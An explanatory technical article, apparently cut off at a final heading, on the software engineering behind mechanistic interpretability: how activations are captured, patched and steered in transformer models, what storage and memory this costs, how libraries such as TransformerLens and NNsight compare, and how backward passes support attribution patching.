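# Engineering infrastructure for mechanistic interpretability: running instrumented passes, extracting activations and steering large models

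## What does interpretability research need from the software that runs a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Developers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training sets its billions of weights, and nobody designs the procedure those weights carry out. Interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to meet a practical goal such as tighter control.

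Interpretability research relies on numbers that exist only briefly inside a running model. The software has to record them, and for many experiments it also has to change them before the model finishes computing. This takes a few lines of Python on a small model, but substantial engineering work on one that fills eight GPUs and serves many requests at once.

### One token's path through the model

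Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are openly downloadable, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions: 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

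1. **Embedding.** The model looks up the token in a table that holds one row of 4,096 numbers for every vocabulary entry. This row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer.
2. **Attention.** Each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token so far, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. A further matrix maps the outputs of all heads back to 4,096 numbers, and the model adds these to the residual stream.
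3. **MLP.** A multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block, widens the vector to 14,336 numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function, narrows the result to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the residual stream.
4. **Logits.** Steps 2 and 3 repeat in all 32 layers. An unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into 128,000 logits, one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples the next token from them.

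For the token at position *i*, one layer therefore amounts to two additions:

x_mid = x + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions, and every other step works on each token separately. Layer normalisation gives both blocks a rescaled copy of the vector and leaves the residual stream itself unscaled. "The input to attention" can therefore mean the vector before or after rescaling, and researchers have to specify which.

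An activation is any tensor that the network computes inside a layer while it processes an input. Some authors write "representation" or "hidden state" for much the same thing. A forward pass is one run of the steps above, from tokens to logits. A backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse, starting from a single number that the researcher picks, such as the logit for "Paris". It uses the chain rule to compute a gradient for each activation, which measures how much that number would change if the activation changed slightly.

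The additions matter to researchers because they make the final vector a plain sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum of contributions from every head, every MLP and the original embedding. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 such terms: 1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and one embedding. If researchers hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, they can read off how much each component pushed the model towards "Paris". But standard code never computes a single head's contribution to the residual stream, because it joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by the output matrix in one operation. To get each head's contribution, the researcher has to cut the joined vector into slices and multiply each slice by its own part of the matrix.

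### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Generating an answer takes many forward passes. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023), which introduced the inference engine vLLM, divides the work into two phases. In the first, which engineers now call prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, because all its tokens are available from the start. Each layer produces a matrix with one row per prompt token. In the second phase, decode, each pass takes in only the newest token and produces the next one, so each layer produces one row per request.

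The new token's attention still needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The engine stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Llama-3.1-8B has only 8 key/value heads for its 32 query heads, which limits the cache to 4 KB per token in each layer, or 128 KB per token in total. Older designs need far more. Kwon and colleagues calculate 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, an earlier Meta model, and *vToken* (2026) puts the cache of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model above 25 GB for one 32,000-token context.

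Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains why prefill and decode run at such different speeds. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, because the GPU has many tokens to work on at once. Memory bandwidth limits decode, because the GPU has to load all the weights and the cache from memory to compute one token.

During decode, an instrumented pass (one in which extra code reads or changes internal tensors) exposes only the newest token's activations. A researcher who wants the residual stream at an earlier token must capture it when the model first processes that token, because the cache holds only 2,048 numbers per token and layer, too few to reconstruct the 4,096-number residual vector. Changing the residual stream during prefill has lasting effects, because it alters the keys and values that later layers put in the cache, and every token the model generates afterwards attends to them.

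An experiment that only needs to read activations can avoid collecting them during decode. The text is generated first, then run through the model as if it were a prompt, so all the activations come from prefill. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this method in its account of collecting activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking.

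### Four operations

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a library and a shared service for experiments on the insides of trained networks. It describes a pattern common to this research, in which researchers insert their own code between the network's computational steps. This code mostly reads an activation, changes it, replaces it with one from another run, or takes a gradient with respect to it.

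A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation, so it only needs the software to read activations. To test whether a model represents the tense of a sentence, a researcher might run several thousand labelled sentences through it, save the residual stream at the last token after layer 16, and fit a logistic regression with 4,096 weights to the saved vectors. The last token is a common choice because it is the only position with access to the entire input, a reason given in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which applies probes and patching to a 32-layer model of the same width as Llama-3.1-8B. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information but not that the model uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods then have to confirm.

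Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also starts with reading activations, but on a much larger scale. An SAE is a two-layer network with a very wide middle that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can name. Each feature is active on only a small share of tokens, so the training set must be large for the rarer features to appear often enough to learn. Goodfire's figures are tens of millions of tokens for smaller models and billions for Kimi K2 Thinking.

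Steering changes an activation. The researcher might average the layer-16 activations over a set of polite replies, subtract the average over a set of rude ones, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add the result to the residual stream at layer 16 for every new token. Smaller edits can work too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of the 14,336 neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

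Some methods read and change activations in the same pass. *OrigaMI* (2026), a design for a serving system that runs interpretability applications, gives the example of conditional steering, in which the code compares the activation at one layer with a condition vector and, if the condition holds, adds a refusal vector at a later layer. A file of activations that arrives after the pass has ended is too late for this. The software has to run the researcher's code at the right point between two layers, while the pass waits or continues, and the code can base a change only on values the model has already computed.

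Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The researcher runs the Italian prompt and saves its activations, then runs the French prompt and overwrites one activation with its Italian counterpart. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method cannot detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer must be a city. To support patching, the software must keep one run's activations available during another and match corresponding positions in the two prompts.

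Researchers also use replacement to test an SAE. They swap the true activation for the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes. Sharkey and colleagues report that using reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE in GPT-4 raised its language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Each patch costs a forward pass. Testing every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B on one pair of prompts takes 1,024 passes, and testing every neuron takes 458,752, before one begins to distinguish between token positions. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all of these effects together:

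estimated effect ≈ (a_Italy − a_France) · gradient of [logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)] at a_France

Here *a* stands for the activation under test. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, for every component at once. The method loses some accuracy because the formula treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Ferrando and colleagues note a related problem with gradient methods, called saturation, in which the gradient can be close to zero at an input that matters a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues say that such approximations work well in practice but that it remains unclear whether they are adequate. They describe attribution patching as a way to find candidates for real patches, so a laboratory that adopts it still needs software that can patch.

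### How much data this produces

In 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes. A residual-stream vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so it takes 8 KB per token per layer. Saving the vector after each of the 32 layers takes 256 KB per token, or about 262 GB for a million tokens, which is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of other tensors an experiment might use (a KB here is 1,024 bytes and a GB is a billion bytes).

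| What one saves | Numbers per token and layer | One token, whole model | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 4,096 | 256 KB | 262 GB |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 896 KB | 918 GB |
| Keys and values | 2,048 | 128 KB | 131 GB |
| Logits (once, after the last layer) | 128,000 | 250 KB | 256 GB |
| The text itself | – | about 4 bytes | about 4 MB |

The last row is what a serving system normally takes in and returns. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so the residual stream takes up more than 60,000 times as much space as the text that produced it. Few experiments save everything. A probe may need one layer at one position, which is 8 KB per example, so its dataset fits on a laptop. SAE training needs one layer at every position, which comes to about 8 TB for a billion tokens even with this fairly small model, enough to make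 storage itself a problem.

Attention weights are worse, because they grow with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the full matrix of one head takes 134 MB. The matrices for all the heads in one layer take 4.3 GB, and those for the whole model take 137 GB.

### Why fast inference gets in the way

An inference engine returns none of this. Gordic explains that after a forward pass, vLLM gathers the hidden states at each sequence's final position, computes logits from those alone and samples a token. The user receives the generated text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces offer no access to activations or gradients.

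The engine also leaves little memory for storing activations. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB GPU, where the weights take about 65% of the memory and the KV cache close to 30%. Activations and other data share the rest, roughly 2 GB. That is enough for normal serving because the engine can reuse a layer's working memory as soon as the next layer has its input. Keeping the residual stream from all 40 layers would fill 2 GB after about 5,000 tokens. Any more space would have to come out of the KV cache, which would reduce the number of requests the engine could serve at a time.

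Some values never reach main GPU memory. Standard attention writes the full matrix of scores to memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads them again. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a method that computes the same output in small tiles in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, without writing out the full matrix. Most of its speed comes from avoiding that memory traffic. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes it as the default across modern language-model software. A researcher who wants to see which tokens a head attended to therefore has to compute the full matrix of weights separately or switch to a slower implementation.

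Most of the engineering in the field arises from a conflict between researchers, who want access to every intermediate value, and engines, which owe much of their speed to overwriting those values or never storing them. Other optimisations, which mix the tokens of unrelated requests or replay recorded sequences of GPU operations, also make it harder to insert code at a chosen point. Simple, slow code works for small models and small datasets but is too slow for the largest. At 100 tokens per second, the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire wanted from Kimi K2 Thinking would have taken about 347 days of continuous running. Researchers at that scale have to extract activations from the fast engine itself, and each copy uses some of the memory and time that the engine was built to save.

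## How do research libraries read and change activations inside a model?

The simplest way to reach an activation is to run the model in PyTorch, the Python framework that most open models use, and attach code to the model's parts. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer is a module containing smaller modules, including an attention block and an MLP, which in turn contain modules for their matrices. Every module has a `forward` method that computes its output. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module runs, and most interpretability libraries use hooks internally.

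### Plain PyTorch hooks

Registering a hook on a module returns a handle that can be used to remove it later. A forward pre-hook runs just before the module and receives its inputs. A forward hook runs just after the module and receives both its inputs and its output. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the input or output. Otherwise, the pass continues with the existing tensor. Hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, each on the result of the previous one, though `prepend=True` puts a new hook first.

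The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" needs one pre-hook. The code below is a shortened version of the code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. `lm` is Llama-3.1-8B, and `tokenizer` converts text to tokens.

```python
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

handle = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
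out = lm(**tokenizer("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
```

The module `down_proj` is the MLP's narrowing matrix, so its input holds the neurons' values. PyTorch passes the hook a tuple of inputs, and item 0 is a tensor with axes for prompts, token positions and neurons. The assignment sets three neurons to 10 at the last position of every prompt. The function returns nothing because it overwrites the tensor in place.

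The index −1 can select the wrong token. If the hook stays in place while the model generates an answer, PyTorch calls it on every forward pass, so it changes the activations at the prompt's last token during prefill and at every new token during decode. In a batch of prompts with different lengths, the tokenizer pads the shorter ones, and if it pads them on the right, −1 selects a padding token.

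Tuples cause another common fault. Layers in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, return a tuple whose item 0 is the residual stream, according to NDIF's *nnsight*, the package description of a library covered below. If a hook on such a layer returns only the edited tensor, the model's code takes item 0 of that tensor, which is the first prompt in the batch, and the pass either crashes or continues with the wrong data. The return format also differs between models and software versions. According to commit messages in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a September 2026 copy of another library's repository, the layer code of the original GPT crashes unless attention returns a list, and version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library switched the blocks of one model family from tuples to plain tensors.

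Hooks can also stay attached after the experiment ends. If the model raises an error in the code above, Python never reaches `handle.remove()`, and running the notebook cell again adds a second hook. Setting neurons to 10 twice has the same effect as setting them once, but two copies of a steering hook add the vector twice. A `try`/`finally` block, or a library that removes hooks automatically, prevents this.

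In-place edits overwrite memory that other code may share. In Hugging Face's Llama code, each layer keeps a reference to the residual stream, passes the same tensor to layer normalisation, and later adds the attention block's output to that tensor. A pre-hook that edits the normalisation's input in place therefore changes the residual stream itself. If the hook edits a copy and returns it, only the attention block receives the change. Both versions run without an error, but they test different hypotheses. A later in-place edit can also change a "clean" activation that the researcher saved without copying.

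A saved tensor keeps its GPU memory for as long as any Python variable refers to it. Llama-3.1-8B's weights leave about 64 GB free on an 80 GB GPU, and a hook that stores the residual stream from all 32 layers fills that space after about 240,000 tokens. Saving only the last token may not help, because a PyTorch slice is a view of the full tensor and keeps all of it in memory. For a 1,000-token prompt, that means 8 MB per layer instead of 8 KB. If PyTorch is tracking gradients, each saved tensor also keeps in memory the earlier tensors needed to compute those gradients. Researchers avoid both problems by switching off gradient tracking and copying the slice to CPU memory inside the hook.

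Careful code can deal with all of these faults, but plain hooks have two other limits. They fire only at module boundaries, so they miss values that a module computes and uses internally, such as the attention weights. Hook code also depends on each model's module names. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`, so a script written for one fails on the other.

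### TransformerLens and its named hook points

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found few open tools for studying a model's internals. He modelled its interface on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, according to the TransformerLens README. Versions 1 and 2 solved the naming problem by loading other developers' weights into the library's own transformer implementation, a class called `HookedTransformer`.

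The developers placed hook points throughout this implementation. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines these as identity modules at named positions. An identity module returns its input unchanged, so it has no effect until someone attaches a hook. Because the developers wrote the forward pass themselves, they could put hook points between steps that other code performs inside a single module. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` gives the outputs of all attention heads in layer 5 before the output matrix combines them. A researcher can disable head 3 by setting its slice to zero, and the same code works on any supported model.

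Most work uses two functions. `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. By default it saves every activation, but a name filter can limit it to the ones the researcher needs. `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for one pass and removes them afterwards, but hooks added by hand stay in place until the researcher calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`. For activation patching, `run_with_cache` saves a tensor from one prompt, and a hook passed to `run_with_hooks` returns that tensor during a pass on another prompt.

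### Folding and centring the weights

`HookedTransformer` also changed the weights as it loaded them, to make the residual stream easier to interpret. Layer normalisation has four steps. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain *w*, and adds a learned bias *b*. The last two steps are linear, and so is the matrix *W*, with bias *B*, that reads the result. One matrix can therefore do the work of both. With x̂ for the vector after the first two steps, *further comments*, a file from the project's documentation, gives the algebra in this form:

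(x̂ · diag(w) + b) W + B = x̂ W_eff + B_eff

W_eff = diag(w) W,  B_eff = B + b W

If the gain doubles a coordinate and *W* then multiplies it by 3, the folded matrix multiplies it by 6. Folding preserves the computation up to rounding. The division by the standard deviation is not linear, so it remains a separate step.

Centring relies on every block subtracting the mean before it reads the residual stream, so that the mean of anything written to the stream has no effect. The library therefore subtracts this mean in advance from the weights of every component that writes to the stream, so a contribution of (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). It also centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

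These changes help researchers split the logits into contributions from heads and MLPs, because the final gain is already part of the unembedding matrix and no contribution contains a mean that later layers would discard. But centring is valid only if every block subtracts the mean. Llama's normalisation, RMSNorm, only divides by the vector's root mean square and applies a gain, so centring is not valid for Llama, although folding still is.

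Even when the conversion is valid, the activations differ from those of the original code. A probe trained on the original activations may depend on the mean that centring removes. The logits also differ, so TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises against using processed weights in comparisons with Hugging Face. Conversion can also fail without raising an error. According to a TransformerLens commit message, the library gave some bias terms in StarCoder2, a code model, the wrong shape, which shifted log-probabilities by 0.03 until the developers fixed it.

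### Version 3 wraps the original model

Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the biggest problem with the old design was adding new models. Each new architecture had to be substantially rewritten inside the library, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Version 2 launched with roughly two dozen model families, and support lagged behind the field. Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3 on 17 April.

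Small differences matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs, called experts. A rounding error can change which experts are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a logit error with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for Mixtral in half precision.

Version 3 of TransformerLens runs Hugging Face's own model code. Its main class, `TransformerBridge`, loads the original model, and an adapter for each architecture maps that model's modules to standard components such as `blocks`, `attn` and `mlp`. The bridge registers hook points under uniform names. It covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, and the project's developers reported more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models by September 2026. Part of this growth came from AI-written code, including a change that lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author and added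 more than two dozen adapters.

A model is listed as supported if it has an adapter, even if it hasn't been fully tested. The maintainers could not run the larger models on their own hardware. For Laguna, a coding model whose published versions have at least 33 billion parameters, they checked the adapter on a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights, and left testing of the published versions to someone with larger machines.

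Wrapping still leaves some rewritten code, because for many architectures the bridge recomputes attention itself to expose the internal steps. The version for GLM-4.7-Flash did not apply a setting for how the model encodes token positions, and its attention output was off by about 0.005 until the developers corrected it. For nanochat, a small model that orders the attention steps differently, the bridge leaves attention to Hugging Face and attaches hooks only to the projections and normalisations around it. Researchers who need attention weights should check what the hook point returns for their architecture.

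Old scripts can run on TransformerLens version 3 but give different numbers, because the bridge loads the weights without folding or centring them. According to the migration guide, users who depend on these steps should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

Hook names have changed as well. The residual stream entering the first layer was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. According to the migration guide, old names keep working, but the compatibility page restricts many of them to compatibility mode, so the new names are safer for new code. One new name, `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`, is ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists it both as the attention output and as the residual stream after that output is added. Researchers can check which it is by adding the layer's input to the tensor. If the sum equals the input of the second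 layer normalisation, the hook holds only the attention output.

Version 3.0 also dropped the option to split a model across several GPUs, which matters for models much larger than Llama-3.1-8B. A later change, included in the September copy of the repository, adds multi-GPU loading to the bridge.

### NNsight and the intervention graph

NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, also keeps the original model code, but it changes how researchers write the experiment. They put ordinary PyTorch statements inside a tracing context, a Python `with` block in which every module's input and output is available by name. The three-neuron experiment becomes:

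```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

There is no hook to define or remove. The call to `save()` keeps a value after the block ends, and NNsight discards the rest.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the statements do not execute as Python reaches them. NNsight intercepts basic Python operations and all 217 of PyTorch's fundamental tensor operations, and records each one in an intervention graph. The formal description starts from the model's own computation graph, in which variable nodes stand for values such as tensors and apply nodes stand for operations. In NNsight the apply nodes are PyTorch modules. The researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph of the same type, and two kinds of edge connect it to the model:

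- A getter runs from a variable in the model to an operation in the edit. In the example, it carries the input of `down_proj` to the assignment.
- A setter runs from a variable in the edit back to an operation in the model. Here it carries the changed tensor to `down_proj`.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. If a getter runs from model variable *v* to edit operation *a′*, and a setter runs from edit variable *v′* to model operation *a*, there can be no path from *a* to *v* or from *v′* to *a′*. An edit therefore cannot read layer 20 and write the result into layer 10 of the same pass, because layer 20's value depends on layer 10. The researcher has to use two passes, saving the value in the first and inserting it in the second. A researcher can steer layer 10 and record layer 20 as separate edits, because the recorded value does not affect the change.

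NNsight can store an explicit graph as a JSON file and send it to another computer, so the same experiment can run locally or on NDIF, the team's shared service for large models. But no activation exists yet when Python reads the line that uses it, so a `print` shows no numbers and an ordinary `if` cannot test an activation's value. PyTorch's FakeTensor system helps a little by checking shapes and data types in advance.

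Later releases execute the code differently. For version 0.6.2, NDIF describes four steps:

1. NNsight captures the source code of the `with` block as a syntax tree, a structured form of the program text, and skips the block in the main program.
2. It runs the captured code in a separate worker thread.
3. When the code asks for a module's `.output`, the thread pauses until the model has computed it.
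4. A PyTorch hook on that module passes the real tensor to the waiting thread.

The description of version 0.6.2 does not mention an intervention graph. Since the worker thread handles real tensors, the researcher can print them or use them in an `if` statement. The ban on loops is stricter in this version. The published rule did not restrict the order of the lines, but code for version 0.6.2 must access modules in the order in which the model runs them. If the code accesses layer 5 and then tries to access layer 2, layer 2 has already finished, so NNsight raises an `OutOfOrderError`.

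One trace can hold several prompts, each with its own worker thread. NNsight runs the threads one at a time, so code for the second prompt can use a value from the first. NDIF's example copies the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower is in" over those of six placeholder tokens, completing the patch in one batched forward pass.

NNsight's `.source` property gets around the module-boundary limit by rewriting a module's `forward` method so that every operation inside it is accessible, including the attention function in GPT-2. The operations' names, such as `attention_interface_0`, come from the source code, so an update to Hugging Face's code can break a script that uses them. Users still have to write `output[0]` for a GPT-2 layer because its output is a tuple. During generation, code placed after an open-ended loop over new tokens never runs, because the loop keeps waiting for another token.

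The same interface covers gradients and the inference engine vLLM. It also accepts any PyTorch network, whether or not it is a language model.

### pyvene, baukit, nnterp and Penzai

Instead of writing step-by-step code, a pyvene user writes a configuration that specifies which activations to collect or overwrite, and the library adds the hooks to the model. This suits experiments that repeat one kind of intervention at many locations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe pyvene as a higher-level abstraction that can also run on top of NNsight.

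Baukit stays closest to plain PyTorch, with a set of helper functions for recording and editing activations in a local model. It does not store experiments in a form like the intervention graph, so it cannot send them to a remote machine.

Dumas's *nnterp*, a library built on NNsight, addresses the naming problem by keeping the Hugging Face implementation and renaming its modules to one standard scheme. Version 3 of TransformerLens similarly combines original code with uniform names.

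Penzai is a library for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. It takes a functional approach, where the researcher treats the model as a data structure and makes a modified copy with extra or different parts. The original stays unchanged, so no hook can remain on it by accident. However, most open models are released as PyTorch code, which Penzai cannot run directly.

### Choosing a library

Speed gives little reason to prefer one PyTorch library over another. In results published by early 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four of them on a machine with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a 24-core Intel Xeon processor. They measured how long each library took to load each model and to run activation patching on one batch of 32 sentences from a standard test set, in which the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

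| Library | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.073 s | 0.220 s | 0.352 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.074 s | 0.222 s | 0.348 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.205 s | 0.208 s | 0.332 s |
| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.073 s | 0.227 s | 0.335 s |

On the two larger models, the libraries' patching times are within about 10% of each other. On GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others. The paper omits this exception from its overall conclusion that the speeds are comparable. TransformerLens was also slow to load, probably because it converted the weights. The extra 15 seconds of loading would be enough for about 45 patches on Llama-3.1-8B, so the delay matters little in an experiment that tests all 1,024 heads. The figures predate the bridge in TransformerLens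 3 and the worker threads in NNsight 0.6.2, so they don't measure the speed of either.

The more important differences concern names, new architectures, debugging and how closely the instrumented model follows the original.

| Design | Names | New architecture | Debugging | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | Differ by model | Works immediately | Simple functions, but stray hooks and shared memory cause silent errors | Runs unchanged |
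| TransformerLens 1–2 | Uniform | Needs a rewrite of the model | Hook points inside attention, automatic removal | Replaced, with converted weights by default |
| TransformerLens 3 | Uniform | Needs an adapter | An error may lie in the model, the adapter or the weight processing | Mostly kept, with original weights by default |
| NNsight 0.6.2 | Differ by model | Works immediately | Real tensors, but strict order and code in a separate thread | Kept, except where `.source` rewrites a method |
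| nnterp | Uniform | Needs a mapping of names | As for NNsight | Kept |

Plain hooks or NNsight are practical for a newly released model because neither needs someone to write an adapter first. TransformerLens is more useful for comparing many models or studying individual heads, because its uniform names and ready-made access to attention save a lot of work. Researchers who reuse a probe, steering vector or SAE should load the model with the same weight processing its creator used. When results from TransformerLens version 3 look wrong, compatibility mode with `no_processing=True` keeps the old hook names but does not change the weights, so researchers can distinguish errors in the forward pass from errors in the conversion.

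## How are backward passes instrumented, and what do they cost?

Patching every site in a model takes thousands of forward passes, while one backward pass estimates the effects of all those patches. But the backward pass needs values computed during the forward pass, so the software uses more memory to keep tensors it would normally overwrite.

### What PyTorch stores

PyTorch computes gradients by automatic differentiation, or autograd. During the forward pass, it records each operation and the tensors needed to compute its derivative. The backward pass then goes through this record in reverse.

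What PyTorch has to store depends on the operation. For a matrix multiplication y = Wx, with *g* as the gradient at *y*, the two results are:

gradient at x = Wᵀg

gradient at W = g xᵀ

Training needs gradients with respect to both activations and weights. An interpretability experiment usually needs only the activation gradients, and computing these for a linear layer requires its weights *W* but not its input *x*. Freezing the weights (`requires_grad_(False)` in PyTorch) skips the weight gradients, which saves 16 GB of memory for Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit precision.

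Freezing the weights reduces the stored activations much less, because most of them are kept for the backward pass through nonlinear operations. Llama's MLP widens the vector with two matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one result and multiplies it by the other. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so PyTorch must keep both, plus the input of the nonlinear function. It also keeps the queries, keys and values for attention, and the input for normalisation. With FlashAttention, this adds up to about 61,000 numbers, or 120 KB, per token and layer. The total would be 164 KB with trainable weights, so freezing removes only about a quarter.

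The same arithmetic gives estimates for the larger Llama 3.1 models. Real code often stores more, for example because it normalises in 32-bit precision.

| Model | Weights | Stored activations, 1,000 tokens | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 3.9 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 141 GB | 19 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 810 GB | 57 GB | 4.6 GB |

Checkpointing stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer, which cuts stored activations to about a tenth. When the backward pass reaches a layer, PyTorch runs that layer forward again to recompute its other activations. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about 50% to the computation.

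Checkpointing also interferes with hooks, because PyTorch calls them again during the recomputation. A hook that appends activations to a list will record each layer twice. A hook that patches an activation has to stay attached until the backward pass ends. If a library removes it after the forward pass, PyTorch recomputes the layer without the patch. The error can go unnoticed because PyTorch's default check compares only the shapes, types and devices of the tensors. Hugging Face's Llama code applies checkpointing only in training mode, so calling `model.eval()` turns it off without a warning.

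### Getting the gradient at an internal activation

PyTorch discards the gradients of intermediate tensors as soon as it has used them. Researchers have three common ways to get hold of them:

- Calling `retain_grad()` on an activation tells PyTorch to keep its gradient in the tensor's `.grad` field.
- A tensor hook, registered with `register_hook`, receives the gradient when the backward pass reaches the tensor. It can reduce the gradient to a single number at once, which saves memory, or return a different gradient for PyTorch to pass further down.
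- The researcher can add a tensor of zeros at the site and ask for the gradient of the zeros. The addition leaves the activation unchanged, and because the derivative of a sum with respect to either term is 1, the gradient at the zeros equals the gradient at the activation.

The code below uses the third method on Llama-3.1-8B. `prompt` holds the tokens of "The capital of France is", and `rome` and `paris` are token IDs.

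```python
lm.requires_grad_(False)
zeros = torch.zeros(1, n_tokens, 4096, dtype=lm.dtype,
                    device=lm.device, requires_grad=True)

def add_zeros(module, inputs, output):
    return output + zeros

handle = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.register_forward_hook(add_zeros)
logits = lm(**prompt).logits[0, -1]
(logits[rome] - logits[paris]).backward()
handle.remove()
gradient = zeros.grad
```

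The model adds the MLP's output straight to the residual stream, so this is also the gradient at the residual stream after that layer. If `zeros` is a single vector of 4,096 entries, PyTorch adds it at every position, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients over all positions.

With frozen weights, PyTorch records operations for the backward pass only once it reaches a tensor that requires a gradient. In this example, recording starts at the seventeenth layer (index 16), so the layers below it store nothing. If no tensor requires a gradient, `backward()` raises an error. In NNsight, according to NDIF, the researcher calls `requires_grad_(True)` on the activation and reads its `.grad` inside a `with loss.backward():` block.

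### Attribution patching

Take the French prompt as the run to be patched, and let M be the metric logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). At some site the activation is *a*, and the Italian prompt gives *a* + δ at the same site. Patching changes the metric by Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion around *a* gives:

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same estimate to the connections between components.

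Measuring the effect of the residual stream at each of 32 layers and 100 positions takes 3,200 patched forward passes with exact patching, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, roughly a thousandth of the computation. For *n* inputs and *k* components, attribution patching reduces the number of passes from the order of *nk* to the order of *n* (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Exact patching can start each pass at the patched layer and reuse the results from earlier layers, but that only halves its computation.

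Memory is not a problem at this length. The Italian run needs no gradient tracking, and its saved residual streams take 26 MB. The French run stores about 0.4 GB for the backward pass. A tensor hook at each layer can multiply the gradient by the saved difference and keep one number per position.

### Where the linear estimate fails

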